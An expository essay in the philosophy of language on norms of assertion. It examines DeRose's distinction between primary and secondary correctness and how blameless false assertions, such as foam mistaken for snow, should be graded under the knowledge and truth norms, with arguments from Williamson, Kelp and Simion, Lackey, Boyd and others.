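# Primary and secondary correctness in assertion, and how to grade blameless falsehoods

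## The difference between breaking a rule of assertion and deserving blame for it

To assert something is to state that it is so, normally with a declarative sentence such as "The library shuts at six". A norm of assertion is a rule about what standing a speaker must have towards a claim to assert it properly. Philosophers disagree about what the rule is. On one of the strictest and best-known proposals, the speaker must know the claim to be true. Since nobody can know what is false, every false assertion then breaks the rule, even when the speaker had excellent reasons for it. In 2002 the philosopher Keith DeRose distinguished primary correctness, which is whether the speaker complied with the rule, from secondary correctness, which is whether she could reasonably think that she did.

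Peter Pagin and Neri Marsili give an example in *Assertion*, their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Someone has had a cat for several years. A friend asks whether she has any pets at home, and she answers, "I have a cat at home." Without her knowledge, thieves have just broken in and taken everything she owns, including the cat. Her answer is false, but it is hard to say what she did wrong in giving it. She could not have foreseen the burglary, and she had no better answer to give. "I have no pets" would have been true, but she would have been lying, because she believed she still had the cat.

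### What a norm of assertion is

Much of the current debate goes back to Timothy Williamson, who looked in *Knowing and asserting* (1996) for the rules that constitute assertion, on the model of the rules of a game. Sliding a piece of wood across a board counts as a move in chess only because the rules of chess apply to it. Williamson proposed that, similarly, an utterance counts as an assertion because a certain rule applies to the speaker. The speaker need not obey the rule. A liar breaks it and still makes an assertion, as Reinikainen notes in *Constitutive Rules and Internal Criticism of Assertion*. Williamson compares someone who asserts without the required standing to someone who gives a command without the authority to do so.

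Not everyone accepts the comparison with games. Pagin and Marsili, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, report the objection that chess players settle a dispute by opening the rule book, whereas philosophers of assertion argue from how sentences sound and go on disagreeing. The main candidates for the rule are easy to state all the same:

- Knowledge norm: one must assert something only if one knows it.
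- Truth norm: one must assert something only if it is true.
- Justification norm: one must assert something only if one has good enough reason to believe it.
- Belief norm: one must assert something only if one believes it.

The knowledge norm and the truth norm are factive, so no false assertion can satisfy them. The cat owner broke both by saying something false. But she complied with the belief norm and the justification norm, since she believed what she said and had good reason to.

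These rules concern only the speaker's standing towards the claim. Morality, manners and urgency also bear on what people say, and they can outweigh a norm of assertion. *Assertion and Its Many Norms* quotes Williamson's example of a man who shouts "That is your train" while knowing that he does not know it. It probably is the right train, and his companion has only moments to catch it. Williamson holds that the man breaks the knowledge norm but that other considerations override it. So judging that somebody was right to speak does not settle which norm of assertion is correct, or whether the speaker complied with it.

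### Why require knowledge?

The knowledge norm can look perverse because the cat owner could check her reasons but not, from where she sat, whether a burglar had made them misleading. Williamson bases his case for the norm on three observations about how people talk.

One piece of evidence for the knowledge norm is that listeners may respond to almost any plain assertion with "How do you know?" The question presupposes that the speaker knows, even if she spoke only about the weather, and she cannot acceptably reply that she never claimed to know. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, a speaker who has no answer has to retreat to "I think so" or "probably", which replaces her assertion with something weaker. If people may assert only what they know, as the knowledge norm holds, then a listener may presume that a speaker knows what she has asserted, and may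 ask how. Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, adds that people also decline to assert by saying they don't know. Someone who cannot answer "What time is the meeting?" says "I don't know", although the question was about the meeting, not her knowledge.

Pagin and Marsili consider this the least compelling of the three arguments. A speaker can usually meet the challenge by giving good reasons, without proving that she knows. Listeners also ask "Are you sure?", and the same reasoning would imply that assertion requires certainty, which is more than most defenders of the knowledge norm want.

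The argument from Moore-paradoxical sentences is tighter. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" can be true, yet sounds absurd when anyone asserts it. If *r* stands for "it is raining" and *Kr* for "the speaker knows that it is raining", the sentence has the form *r and not-Kr*.

1. Under the knowledge norm, the speaker may assert the sentence only if she knows the whole of it: *K(r and not-Kr)*.
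2. Whoever knows a conjunction knows each half of it, so *Kr* and *K(not-Kr)*.
3. Whatever anyone knows is true, so *K(not-Kr)* yields *not-Kr*.
4. The speaker would therefore have to know that it is raining and also not know it, which is impossible.

No speaker can satisfy the knowledge norm by asserting "It is raining, but I do not know that it is raining", even when it is raining. The truth norm alone does not rule the assertion out, because the sentence is true whenever it is raining and the speaker does not know it. The justification norm does not obviously rule it out either, since, as Benton points out, a person could have good reason to believe both that it is raining and that she does not know it. Larkin, in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Invariant Standards*, quotes DeRose as counting this argument for the knowledge norm among the account's "most important recommendations".

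Defenders of weaker norms have offered their own explanations, some of which draw on general principles of conversation. Ernest Sosa has also raised a difficulty for the derivation above. It does not explain why "It is raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is" sounds wrong too, at least if a person can know something without knowing that she knows it.

The third argument concerns lotteries. Suppose a fair lottery has sold a million tickets and the draw has taken place, but neither of two friends has heard the result. One says to the other, "Your ticket did not win." The chance that this is true is 999,999 in a million, and selling more tickets would have raised it further. Many people still find it improper to say this outright based on the odds alone, though "Your ticket almost certainly did not win" would be fine. If a high enough probability gave a speaker the right to assert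 something, this speaker would have that right. Williamson's explanation is that the speaker does not know that the ticket lost, which fits the common view that nobody can know this from the odds alone.

This argument depends on the reaction that lottery claims are improper, and several philosophers doubt that they always are. Benton thinks the overall case for the knowledge norm is overwhelming, but he gives lottery claims less weight because even some defenders of the norm do not share the reaction. He is persuaded because one short rule accounts for so many patterns at once. Pagin and Marsili also report a more general doubt, that the same patterns would appear if speakers merely represented themselves as knowing what they assert and no rule required them to know it. The arguments fall short of proof, but they explain why many philosophers accept a rule that the cat owner has broken through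 no fault of her own.

### DeRose's two kinds of propriety

DeRose introduced his distinction in a paper defending contextualism, the view that the standard a person must meet to count as "knowing" something shifts with the conversation. He used the knowledge norm as a premise, and reasonable speakers who turn out not to know were an obvious difficulty for it. He dealt with them in a few lines.

Kenneth Boyd's *Assertion, Practical Reasoning, and Epistemic Separabilism* quotes the passage in which DeRose distinguishes primary from secondary propriety, also called primary and secondary correctness. Speakers who assert properly in the primary sense are those who actually obey the rule. A speaker who asserts something she does not know, but reasonably thinks she knows, breaks the rule blamelessly and "would in some secondary sense be asserting properly". He presents this as true of rules in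 general, not just of rules for assertion. Williamson similarly separates permissible from reasonable assertion.

An assertion is secondarily correct if the speaker reasonably believes that she is complying with the norm. Under the knowledge norm, she must reasonably think that she *knows* the claim, not just that it is true. The friend who says "Your ticket did not win" has excellent reason to think that he is right. But if Williamson is correct about lotteries, he has no good reason to think that he knows it, so his remark is neither primarily nor secondarily correct.

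The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reverse case, in which a speaker satisfies the rule's condition by accident while reasonably believing that she does not. Her assertion is then proper in the primary sense but improper in the secondary sense, and she deserves no praise for complying. With the two cases in which the verdicts agree, there are four combinations, and the table gives a version of the cat owner's answer, "I have a cat at home", for each.

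| The speaker's position | Example | Primary correctness (knowledge norm) | Secondary correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows, and reasonably thinks she knows | The cat is asleep at home, where she left it an hour ago | Yes | Yes |
| Her claim is false, but she reasonably thinks she knows it | Thieves have taken the cat, and nothing could have led her to suspect it | No | Yes |
| She knows, but reasonably thinks she does not | The cat is at home, but a teacher she has good reason to trust has persuaded her that nobody can know anything about a room they cannot see | Yes | No |
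| Her claim is false, and she makes it carelessly | Thieves have taken the cat, and she has skimmed a neighbour's message about the burglary without taking it in | No | No |

The case of the persuaded pupil works only if her teacher's argument has changed her opinion about whether she knows without weakening her actual grounds, an hour-old memory of the cat. Some philosophers would say that a reasonable doubt about whether one knows can destroy the knowledge itself. If the argument has that effect, she no longer complies with the knowledge norm, and her answer fails in both senses.

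Reverse cases also bear on Sosa's puzzle. A speaker who says "It is raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is" may know that it is raining, in which case the first half of her sentence complies with the knowledge norm. But she has admitted that she doesn't know whether she complies. A defender of the norm can therefore argue that her assertion sounds odd because it lacks secondary correctness.

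The careless speaker shows why DeRose's definition includes the word "reasonably". She may feel as sure as the blameless owner. Benton argues that any norm generates a second norm to guide people who try to follow it: if a rule permits an act only under certain conditions, they should refrain whenever they think they don't meet those conditions. The careless speaker doesn't violate this second norm as stated, because she thinks she knows. She still lacks secondary correctness, because the message on her phone gave her good reason to think again. Like DeRose, Benton ties blame to reasonableness.

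### Gettier cases and the truth norm

Some true assertions also break the knowledge norm. In a Gettier case, a belief is true and justified but is not knowledge, because it is true only by luck. If the owner's daughter had brought home a kitten just after the thieves left, "I have a cat at home" would have been true, and the owner would have had good reason to believe it without knowing it. Under the knowledge norm, her answer gets the same grades as the blameless falsehood, because she breaks the rule while reasonably thinking that she keeps it.

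Under the truth norm, defended by Matthew Weiner among others, an assertion need only be true, so the lucky owner's answer fully complies. The secondary question becomes whether the speaker reasonably thought that her claim was *true*, which is usually an easier condition to meet than reasonably thinking that she knew it. This condition also gives evidence a place in the theory, even though the basic rule does not mention it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a requirement to have evidence follows from the requirement of truth, since a speaker who means to say only true things needs some ground for thinking that a given claim is true.

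Three of the four verdicts in the table stay the same under the truth norm. The owner whose cat is asleep at home passes in both senses, the blameless owner still fails only in the primary sense, and the careless owner fails in both. The verdict on the persuaded pupil's answer changes, as do the verdicts on several other assertions.

| Assertion | Knowledge norm | Truth norm |
|---|---|---|
| The persuaded pupil says, correctly, "I have a cat at home" | Primary yes, secondary no | Primary yes, secondary yes |
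| The owner with the unexpected kitten says "I have a cat at home" | Primary no, secondary yes | Primary yes, secondary yes |
| A friend says of a losing ticket, on the odds alone, "Your ticket did not win" | Primary no, secondary no | Primary yes, secondary yes |
| The owner, unaware of the burglary, lies and says "I have no pets" | Primary no, secondary no | Primary yes, secondary no |

Under the truth norm, the pupil's assertion is correct in both senses, because her teacher has shaken her confidence that she *knows* about the cat but left her with every reason to think it is there. We therefore need a different reverse case for the truth norm, and we can use the lie, in which the owner accidentally says something true while reasonably believing it false. This example is simpler than the pupil's because we don't have to decide whether a clever argument can take knowledge away.

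The lottery row shows that the truth norm alone does not explain why "Your ticket did not win" is an odd thing to say. Under that norm, the remark breaks no rule as long as the ticket lost, and the speaker's confidence is as reasonable as the odds allow. Weiner therefore explains the oddity using the general principles of cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described. The knowledge norm explains the oddity directly, but it also implies that the owner of the unexpected kitten broke a rule.

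Under both norms, the burgled owner broke the rule with her original answer, though she reasonably thought she had kept it. Under the justification norm, she did not break the rule, so she needs no excuse. Supporters of that norm must instead explain what is defective about a false assertion when the speaker's reasons were good. Marsili suggests that truth is the aim of assertion, not a condition of permission, so the owner's answer was permissible but fell short of its aim.

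### The parallel with wrongdoing and blame

Moral philosophers commonly separate whether an act was wrong from whether the person who did it deserves blame. Boyd gives the example of an action that is impermissible because it causes a great deal of avoidable pain, although the agent had good reason to expect a different result. A nurse might be in that position if she gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabeled the bottle. She ought not to have given the patient that drug, but it would be unfair to blame her. Conversely, a man who stirs sugar into a rival's tea, thinking it is poison, does the rival no harm but is plainly to blame for what he tried to do.

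Boyd uses the parallel to defend a second way of evaluating assertions, which critics such as Jennifer Lackey and Pascal Engel reject. He also says the parallel has a limit. Someone who lies to spare a friend's feelings may deserve no blame, because the lie was the best thing to do overall. But she knew that what she said was false, so she could not reasonably have thought that she was complying with the knowledge norm or the truth norm, and her assertion lacks secondary correctness. The cat owner, by contrast, is blameless entirely because of what she had reason to believe about her own standing to speak.

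## A reasonable speaker mistakes film-set foam for snow

In 2000 Williamson considered an objection to the knowledge norm based on a speaker much like the burgled cat owner. A man looks out of the window in winter and says, "There is snow outside." Everything looks as it would if there were snow, but the white stuff on the ground is foam, put there by a film crew he doesn't know about. His claim is false, so he does not know it, and he has broken both the knowledge norm and the truth norm. Yet the man is looking straight at what he is talking about, whereas the cat owner relied on an hours-old memory. The man has about as much reason to think that he knows as anyone ever has about the weather.

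### From "no blame" to "no violation"

Critics of the knowledge norm use speakers like this one as counterexamples. Kelp and Simion (2017), in *Criticism and Blame in Action and Assertion*, quote two of them. Jennifer Lackey argues that some speakers assert what they do not know without being open to criticism "in any relevant sense", so proper assertion cannot require knowledge. Igor Douven argues that breaking a rule typically makes a person blameworthy, so the knowledge norm wrongly implies that these speakers deserve blame. Applied to the snow, the reasoning goes as follows:

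1. The man deserves no blame or criticism for saying that there is snow outside.
2. Anyone who breaks the norm of assertion deserves blame or criticism for it.
3. So the man did not break the norm of assertion.
4. If the norm were factive, he would have broken it, because what he said is false.
5. So the norm of assertion is not factive.

If this argument works, it refutes the truth norm along with the knowledge norm. The usual reply is to reject the second premise, at least as a claim about blame. The nurse with the mislabeled bottle suggests that it is false outside assertion. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, report little disagreement that ignorance of the facts removes blame if the person is not at fault for being ignorant. Philosophers do disagree about whether such ignorance also removes the obligation, which would mean that the nurse did nothing wrong. Critics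 of the knowledge norm need something like the more controversial view that it does. Douven's "typically" leaves room for exceptions, and the man at the window is a good candidate for one.

A related complaint is that a rule is of little use to speakers who cannot tell whether they are obeying it. Williamson (2022), in the retrospective essay *Where Did It Come From?*, replies that speakers would sometimes be in this position whatever the norm of assertion was. Someone trying to follow the justification norm can, through no fault of her own, misjudge how good her reasons are. If so, the justification norm has blameless violators too, and its supporters also need an account of excuses.

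### Three versions of the excuse

DeRose, Williamson, and the philosophers John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley all hold that a speaker like the man at the window breaks the knowledge norm but does not deserve the usual blame. Boyd quotes their versions of this view in *Assertion, Practical Reasoning, and Epistemic Separabilism* without choosing between them. The versions differ on what condition the speaker must meet and on how to judge him if he meets it.

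DeRose's version is secondary correctness. The man at the window reasonably thinks that he knows, so his assertion is proper in that sense.

Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, are mainly concerned with a parallel norm for action, which says that people should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. They hold that a speaker who knows that she does not know a claim has no excuse for asserting it. If nobody could expect a speaker to know that she does not know, we may be willing to excuse her. This condition is easier to satisfy than DeRose's, because she need not have any opinion about whether she knows. However, Hawthorne and Stanley do not say that her assertion is proper in any sense. They deny that such speakers are counterexamples to the norm, since the norm explains why they need an excuse.

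Williamson holds that the knowledge norm determines which assertions are permissible, but that a person can reasonably do something impermissible if he reasonably but falsely believes it is permitted. The test is whether it is very probable, on the speaker's evidence, that he knows. If it is reasonable for the man to believe that he knows there is snow outside, and he may assume that knowledge permits assertion, then it is reasonable for him to believe that he may assert it. Other things being equal, it is then reasonable for him to assert it. This explanation does not require a second basic rule of assertion. Williamson later added derivative norms, which concern a speaker's disposition to comply with the knowledge norm.

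None of the three versions protects a speaker merely because she had good reason to believe what she said. Hawthorne and Stanley describe Hannah, whose husband Mordechai goes missing in a war. After five years she reasonably assumes that he is dead and remarries. When Mordechai returns from captivity, he can fairly complain that she should not have remarried without knowing that he had died, and her justified belief does not excuse her. The example concerns an action, but suppose Hannah had also told the registrar, "My first husband is dead." Five years of silence gave her good reason to believe this but not to think that she *knew* it, and she could have worked that out. She is in the same position as the man who tells his friend, on the odds alone, that her lottery ticket did not win.

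Mikkel Gerken, whom Kelp and Simion quote, objects that excuses can protect any norm from any counterexample. Suppose somebody proposed that we must assert only what nobody will ever dispute. If we pointed to a sensible speaker who broke this rule, the proposer could reply that the speaker had an excuse, because she could not have foreseen the dispute. To answer Gerken, defenders of the knowledge norm need an account of excuses that does not depend on their views about assertion, and evidence that the speaker had a norm to break. Kelp and Simion try to provide both.

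### Criticism and blame in a game of Uno

Kelp and Simion begin with actions in general. Their main example is the card game Uno, in which a player must call out "Uno" as she plays her second-to-last card. If she says nothing, she has broken the rule, and the others can fairly tell her, "You didn't call Uno!" In their terms, she is criticisable relative to that rule, as a person is relative to a norm if and only if she violates it. The criticism is legitimate only "prima facie", meaning that other considerations could still make it inappropriate.

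Blame works differently. On their definition, a person is blameless relative to a norm if she complies with it, or if she violates it in one of three ways:

- **An overriding norm.** She breaks the rule in order to comply with a norm that takes precedence. Someone will kill her neighbour if she calls "Uno", so she keeps quiet.
- **Lack of control.** She breaks the rule because her action is not under her control. Her guru has brainwashed her not to call "Uno".
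- **Ignorance.** She breaks the rule because she is unaware that she is breaking it. Nobody has told her that players have to call "Uno".

The words "in order to" and "because" make motive matter. If a player keeps quiet in the hope of winning unnoticed, and learns only afterwards that her silence saved her neighbour's life, she has no excuse under this definition, because she was not trying to save anyone.

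Kelp and Simion add that lack of control and ignorance excuse a violation only when they are themselves blameless. Suppose the player had promised not to go back to her guru, knew he would brainwash her if she did, and went anyway. When she plays her second-to-last card, she cannot help staying silent. But her silence results from a visit she is to blame for, so she is not blameless for breaking the rule. The same is true if she is ignorant of the rule because she broke a promise to read the rules before the game.

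These verdicts are relative to a single norm. Kelp and Simion reserve "blameworthy" for an overall verdict based on every norm that applies to the action. A man who tries to spoil a guest's plans by announcing that it has snowed might be blameless relative to the knowledge norm, if he reasonably thinks he knows it has, and still be to blame for his spite. He would not work as a counterexample to the knowledge norm, because the objection depends on a speaker who seems to have done nothing blameworthy at all.

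Kelp and Simion defend criticising people who are not to blame, though it may seem harsh, because other people learn by watching. A newcomer who sees someone play her second-to-last card without calling "Uno" may do the same in the next game. Saying "You didn't call Uno!" corrects them both without blaming the first player. In assertion, criticism also protects listeners. If a third person hears "There is snow outside" and then "No, that's foam", she will not come away with a false belief. Kelp and Simion think the purpose of assertion is to produce knowledge in listeners.

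Their notion of blamelessness is broader than DeRose's secondary correctness. The man who shouts "That is your train", aware that he does not know it, is blameless relative to the knowledge norm because he breaks it to help his companion. His assertion is not secondarily correct, since he cannot reasonably think that he is complying with the norm. The persuaded pupil's assertion is not secondarily correct either, but she is blameless because she does know about her cat, and anyone who complies with a norm is blameless relative to it. A speaker who breaks the norm because she reasonably believes that she is keeping it is both blameless and secondarily correct.

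### Foam, fake barns and an unread notice

The man at the window does not know that there is snow outside, since there is none, so he violates the knowledge norm and is criticisable relative to it. No weightier norm required him to speak, and he had full control over what he said, so only ignorance could make him blameless. He is unaware that he is violating the norm because he believes he knows. His ignorance also explains why he spoke, assuming he would have said something else if he had heard about the foam. He did nothing wrong in failing to find out, since he had no reason to suspect a film crew was there. He is therefore blameless relative to the knowledge norm.

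Unlike the Uno player, who did not know the rule, he might know perfectly well that he should assert only what he knows. He does not realize that he is breaching this rule because he has mistaken foam for snow. A closer parallel would be an Uno player who knows the rules but mistakes a card lying beside her for one of her own, and so thinks she has two cards left when she has one. Kelp and Simion's definition covers both kinds of ignorance because it requires only that the person be blamelessly unaware of violating the norm. It can therefore also cover speakers who lack the concept of knowledge and have no beliefs about whether they know.

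The definition gives a similar result in a well-known Gettier case, which Kelp and Simion take from Lackey. Wendy looks out of a car and sees the only real barn in the area, unaware that it is surrounded by barn facades that would have fooled her. She says, "There was a barn in the field we just passed." Her claim is true and she has good reason to believe it, but on the usual view she was too lucky to know it. She therefore violates the knowledge norm and is criticisable relative to it. She is also blameless, because she reasonably believes that she knows and had no reason to suspect the facades. She complies with the truth norm, so she needs no excuse under it.

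We can change the snow case to bring in the proviso. Suppose a notice by the front door announces the filming and warns of artificial snow, and the man has walked past it without reading it. His wife is about to drive to the hospital and has asked him to find out what the roads are like. His state of mind is the same as before. He looks out of the window, sees white ground, thinks he knows what it is, and says so. But this time he ought to have read the notice, and his failure to read it is the only reason he doesn't realize he is breaking the norm. So, like the Uno player who promised to read the rules, he no longer has an excuse.

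The speaker is harder to judge if nobody asked him to check anything and he passes a dozen notices on his way home every day. Kelp and Simion's definition does not settle this version, because it requires ignorance to be blameless but does not specify how much a person ought to find out before speaking. In their example, the player's promise makes it obvious that she should have read the rules. Most speakers have promised nothing, so we have to decide what they should have checked by considering things like how much depends on the answer and how easy it was to look.

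The three earlier versions of the excuse also differ in how they treat a man who never read the notice. Hawthorne and Stanley would not excuse the man whose wife asked him to check, because she could expect him to have found out that he did not know. Taken literally, Williamson's test allows that the same man may have spoken reasonably. He never read the notice, so its contents are not part of his evidence, and the evidence he does have makes it very probable that he knows. Under DeRose's version, the answer depends on whether a belief can be reasonable when the believer has skipped an easy check that he was supposed to make. If the man read the notice and then disregarded it, he has no excuse under any of these accounts, because his evidence includes the warning.

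### Do these cases support the knowledge norm?

Having argued that the man at the window is no evidence *against* the knowledge norm, Kelp and Simion argue that he is evidence for it, based on how people can respond to criticism. Uno has no rule that a player must call "Duo" as she plays her third-to-last card. If someone complains, "You didn't call Duo!", she can fairly answer, "So what?" She cannot give that answer if the complaint is that she didn't call "Uno", which the rules do require. She can instead insist that she did call it, explain that something more important prevented her, plead ignorance or lack of control, or apologise. They infer that a person can dismiss the complaint that she lacked something if the norm does not require it.

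Suppose someone tells the man at the window, "That's false! What you are seeing is just foam." He would naturally reply, "I'm sorry, I didn't know," and it would be strange for him to say, "So what?" Similarly, someone might tell Wendy that she doesn't know there was a barn, because the area is full of fakes. Benton regards "You don't know that!" as an especially aggressive challenge, since it explicitly rejects the speaker's authority to make the claim. Kelp and Simion think Wendy can't dismiss it either. If both speakers had complied with the norm of assertion, as the critics maintain, they should have been able to dismiss these complaints as irrelevant.

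Kelp and Simion consider a speaker who does seem able to dismiss such a complaint. Before experts have reached a consensus on global warming, she says that it is happening. A listener objects that she doesn't know that, because many scientists disagree. She replies, "Well, okay", but adds that there is still good reason to believe it. If her reply fully answers the complaint, good reasons were enough for her to assert it.

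They argue that she has retreated to a weaker claim. Suppose she later says that temperatures on Earth are rising, and when the listener challenges this too, she replies that the two of them have already established that global warming is happening. The listener can fairly object that they established only that there was good reason to believe it. If she had successfully defended her original assertion, she could have relied on it for the rest of the conversation. This is a good reply to the example, and it fits the way people ordinarily back down. The man at the window could say, "Well, it certainly looked like snow", but he would no longer be claiming that there was snow.

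The positive argument is less convincing. The snow case cannot favour the knowledge norm over the truth norm, because the man broke both. Only Wendy's case could do that, and people may not share Kelp and Simion's reaction to it. If someone told her about the facades, she might sensibly answer, "But that one was a barn", which concedes very little.

Using "So what?" as a test for norms also has a problem. Suppose a darts player aims carefully and misses the board, and her partner says, "You didn't even hit the board!" "So what?" would be a poor answer and "Sorry" a good one, but no rule of darts requires a player to hit the board. She has failed at what she was trying to do. A defender of the justification norm can say the same about the man at the window, using Marsili's suggestion that truth is the aim of assertion. He was permitted to speak, but his assertion missed its aim, and he cannot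 dismiss that as irrelevant. To rule out this explanation, Kelp and Simion would need a kind of criticism that is fair when someone has broken a rule but not when she has merely failed.

Kelp and Simion set aside selfless assertions, in which a speaker says what the evidence supports without believing it. Their example, also from Lackey, is Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade. She believes in creationism and rejects evolutionary theory, but recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her. She considers it her duty to teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this, so she does not know it, and she breaks the knowledge norm.

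Stella cannot plead ignorance, because she knows that she does not believe what she is saying. If her duty as a teacher overrode the knowledge norm, she would be like the man who shouts about the train, who makes an improper assertion for a good cause, whereas Lackey claims that speakers like Stella are not open to any relevant criticism. Kelp and Simion accept that their account of blame does not handle her case and point to other treatments. One is Kelp's theory, on which an assertion is good if it is disposed to give listeners knowledge. Stella's lesson meets that standard even though she breaks the knowledge norm, but the mistaken remark about snow does not. DeRose's distinction does not help Stella, because she does not think that she knows what she tells the class, or even that it is true, so her assertion lacks secondary correctness under both the knowledge norm and the truth norm.

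## A quarterback crosses the line unawares, and whether an assertion can be graded twice

DeRose's distinction assumes that one assertion can receive two different verdicts under the same norm. Jennifer Lackey, who devised the example of Stella, denies this, using an example from American football. A player may throw the ball forward only from behind the line of scrimmage, the line across the field where the play began. Toby, a quarterback, loses a contact lens during a play, steps over the line without realising it and throws a forward pass. Boyd, who retells the example in *Assertion, Practical Reasoning, and Epistemic Separabilism*, stipulates that Toby's blurred vision gives him a justified but false belief that he is still behind the line. The referee penalises him anyway, because the rules make no exception for understandable mistakes.

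In the opposite case, Toby again loses the lens and has no particular reason to think he is behind the line, but by luck he is. His pass is legal, and the rules don't penalise him for being lucky.

Lackey concludes that each pass has only one status. Toby plays improperly if he crosses the line, even if his mistake is forgivable, and properly if he stays behind it, even if only by luck. She holds that assertion works the same way, and that "there is simply no room for acts being secondarily proper or improper." A speaker has broken the norm if she is open to criticism as an asserter, as opposed to criticism for being rude or tactless, and otherwise she has kept it.

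Engel (2008), in *In What Sense Is Knowledge the Norm of Assertion?*, agrees that the distinction is "spurious". If he drives over a yellow line without noticing, a policeman can still fine him. His ignorance may excuse him, but he still broke the rule. Yet Engel defends the knowledge norm, whereas Lackey rejects it. Lackey's reaction is that the man who mistook foam for snow is not open to criticism, and she infers from this that he broke no norm. Engel starts from the norm instead, and infers that the man broke it and may have an excuse.

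The football example fits Engel's view better than Lackey's. If assertion works like football, the man at the window broke the norm just as Toby broke the rule, and on Kelp and Simion's definitions both are criticisable but blameless. Lackey thinks that Toby deserves his penalty but that the man deserves no criticism at all, so she needs a difference between the two cases, which the analogy does not provide.

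Engel's disagreement with DeRose is small. He separates the conditions for a correct assertion from how a speaker grasps the norm and tries to apply it. He accepts that speakers can have excuses and only refuses to call an excused violation "proper" in any sense. DeRose could give up that word without giving up much else. Lackey's objection goes deeper, because she denies there is any second way to evaluate Toby as a football player.

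### A deliberate foul in basketball

Boyd replies with an example from another sport. Bobby's basketball team, the Canines, is two points behind the Arachnids with 20 seconds left, and the Arachnids have the ball. North American professional basketball gives a team 24 seconds to shoot, so the Arachnids can win by holding on to the ball. Bobby deliberately fouls the player who has it. The foul stops the clock and gives the Arachnids free throws, but they may miss, which would give the Canines a chance.

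Bobby has broken a rule, and the referee penalises him. But if he had kept the rule, everyone on his side would have criticised him for poor play. Either way, he can be criticised as a basketball player in one respect but not in another. Lackey cannot answer that the foul was simply proper, because then the referee would have been wrong to penalise it. Boyd concludes that we can evaluate the same act in sport in two ways, and that we can do the same with assertion if Lackey's analogy is good. He calls the view that we can evaluate speakers in two ways epistemic separabilism.

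An obvious objection is that the example involves two separate standards, the rules of basketball and the pursuit of victory. Differing verdicts would then be no more surprising than a good player being a compulsive liar. Boyd answers that both verdicts on the foul are about Bobby *as a basketball player*, so they fall within a single domain.

This refutes the claim that we can judge a player only by whether he kept the rules, but it does not produce the second grade that DeRose needs. Bobby knows he is committing a foul, so he cannot reasonably think he is complying with the rule. His foul therefore has nothing like secondary correctness, though he gets credit for strategy. The speaker most like him is the man who shouts "That is your train" while aware that he does not know it, except that Bobby's reason for breaking the rule comes from within the game.

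The difference between rules and strategy also recalls Marsili's suggestion that a false assertion can be permissible and still miss its aim. McKinnon (2012), in *Reasonable Assertions*, defends a similar view by comparing assertion to betting. Suppose someone bets £1 on a fair coin toss that pays £3 for heads. The average return is £1.50, so the bet is good even if she loses. If heads paid only £1.50, the average return would be 75p, and the bet would be bad even if she won. McKinnon thinks that a speaker with adequate reasons similarly complies with the norm of assertion, even if what she says is false and so misses the goal of assertion.

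A modified football example would support DeRose better than the basketball foul does. In this version, a coach watches recordings of three passes. Toby crossed the line because he had lost a lens. A second quarterback could see well but crossed it because he was not paying attention. A third had no idea where the line was and threw anyway, but happened to be behind it. The coach has good reason to forgive Toby and reprimand the other two, although the third quarterback's pass was legal. He is judging all three as football players, by how they dealt with this rule, and his judgement might affect whom he picks for the next game. Lackey could reply that the coach is grading the players and not their passes. That would be a fair description, but football would still have two kinds of evaluation, one of which depends on what the player could reasonably think about whether he was complying with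 the rule.

### Rules that people always break blamelessly

Even if an assertion can be given a second grade, defenders of the knowledge norm might be using that grade to protect a rule that nobody really follows. Igor Douven makes this objection with an analogy. Suppose someone claims that the norm is to serve alcohol only to people aged 18 or over, but adds that nobody deserves blame for serving people aged 16 or over. Douven argues that the real norm would then set the minimum age at 16. Similarly, if speakers never deserve blame for asserting what they reasonably think they know, perhaps the norm of assertion requires only that they reasonably think they know it.

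Boyd answers with the example of extremely cunning sixteen-year-olds who carry convincing fake IDs, wear facial prosthetics and casually mention the 1980s. A bartender who serves one of them is always blameless. Yet nobody would amend the law to let cunning sixteen-year-olds drink, because its purpose is to keep alcohol from people too immature to handle it, and a disguise does not make them more mature. If sixteen-year-olds turned out to be generally as mature as eighteen-year-olds, there would be a case for lowering the age. Boyd therefore thinks that blameless violations, however common, should lead us to revise a norm only if they reveal something about its nature or purpose. He admits that he has no definitive test for this.

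The reply defeats Douven's general principle, but it does not settle whether a reasonable false assertion is more like serving a disguised sixteen-year-old or a mature one. That depends on the purpose of assertion. If the purpose is to give listeners knowledge, as Kelp and Simion believe, then "There is snow outside" fails when the ground is covered in foam, and the speaker's excellent evidence is like the fake ID. If the purpose is to let people share well-supported opinions, he has done everything required of him, and Douven's weaker norm looks better. The critics' sense that he broke no rule cannot settle the question on its own, because *Excuse Validation* reports that people tend to deny that someone has broken a rule when they merely excuse her for breaking it.

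### Advice and complexity

In *Norms of Assertion*, Jonathan Kvanvig makes the practical complaint that someone who asks what to do wants one answer. If a theorist replies that one course would be justified and the other excusable, Kvanvig thinks we should say "tell me what to do" again.

Boyd points out that moral advisers do not face this problem. If a nurse asks whether to give a patient the drug in a mislabeled bottle, a colleague who knows about the label will tell her not to. He will not add that in another sense she should, on the grounds that she would be blameless. Boyd allows that assertion is less straightforward, because both grades depend on how well placed the speaker is to judge something. For the primary grade it is the claim itself, and for the secondary grade it is the further claim that she knows it. But someone who asks what to assert is asking only about the claim. A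 neighbour who has seen the film crew will tell the man at the window not to say that there is snow.

Advising is easy for Boyd's adviser, who knows more than the speaker does. A speaker deciding alone will not usually face conflicting instructions either. The man at the window thinks he knows there is snow, so as far as he can tell, speaking would be correct in both senses. The persuaded pupil thinks she does not know about her cat, so speaking seems to her correct in neither sense. Only somebody who can see the speaker's mistake would give the assertion two different grades. Kvanvig's complaint has more force when a speaker is unsure whether she knows. Under the knowledge norm, she should speak only if she knows, and DeRose's secondary standard does not specify how much doubt is too much. Schechter has since built a separate argument on what a mistaken speaker ought to say.

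Kvanvig (2017), in *Reply to Simion*, adds that distinctions between primary and secondary propriety belong in derivative domains such as law, whose norms depend partly on more fundamental ones. But moral philosophers draw the same kind of distinction between wrongdoing and blame, and morality is not obviously derivative.

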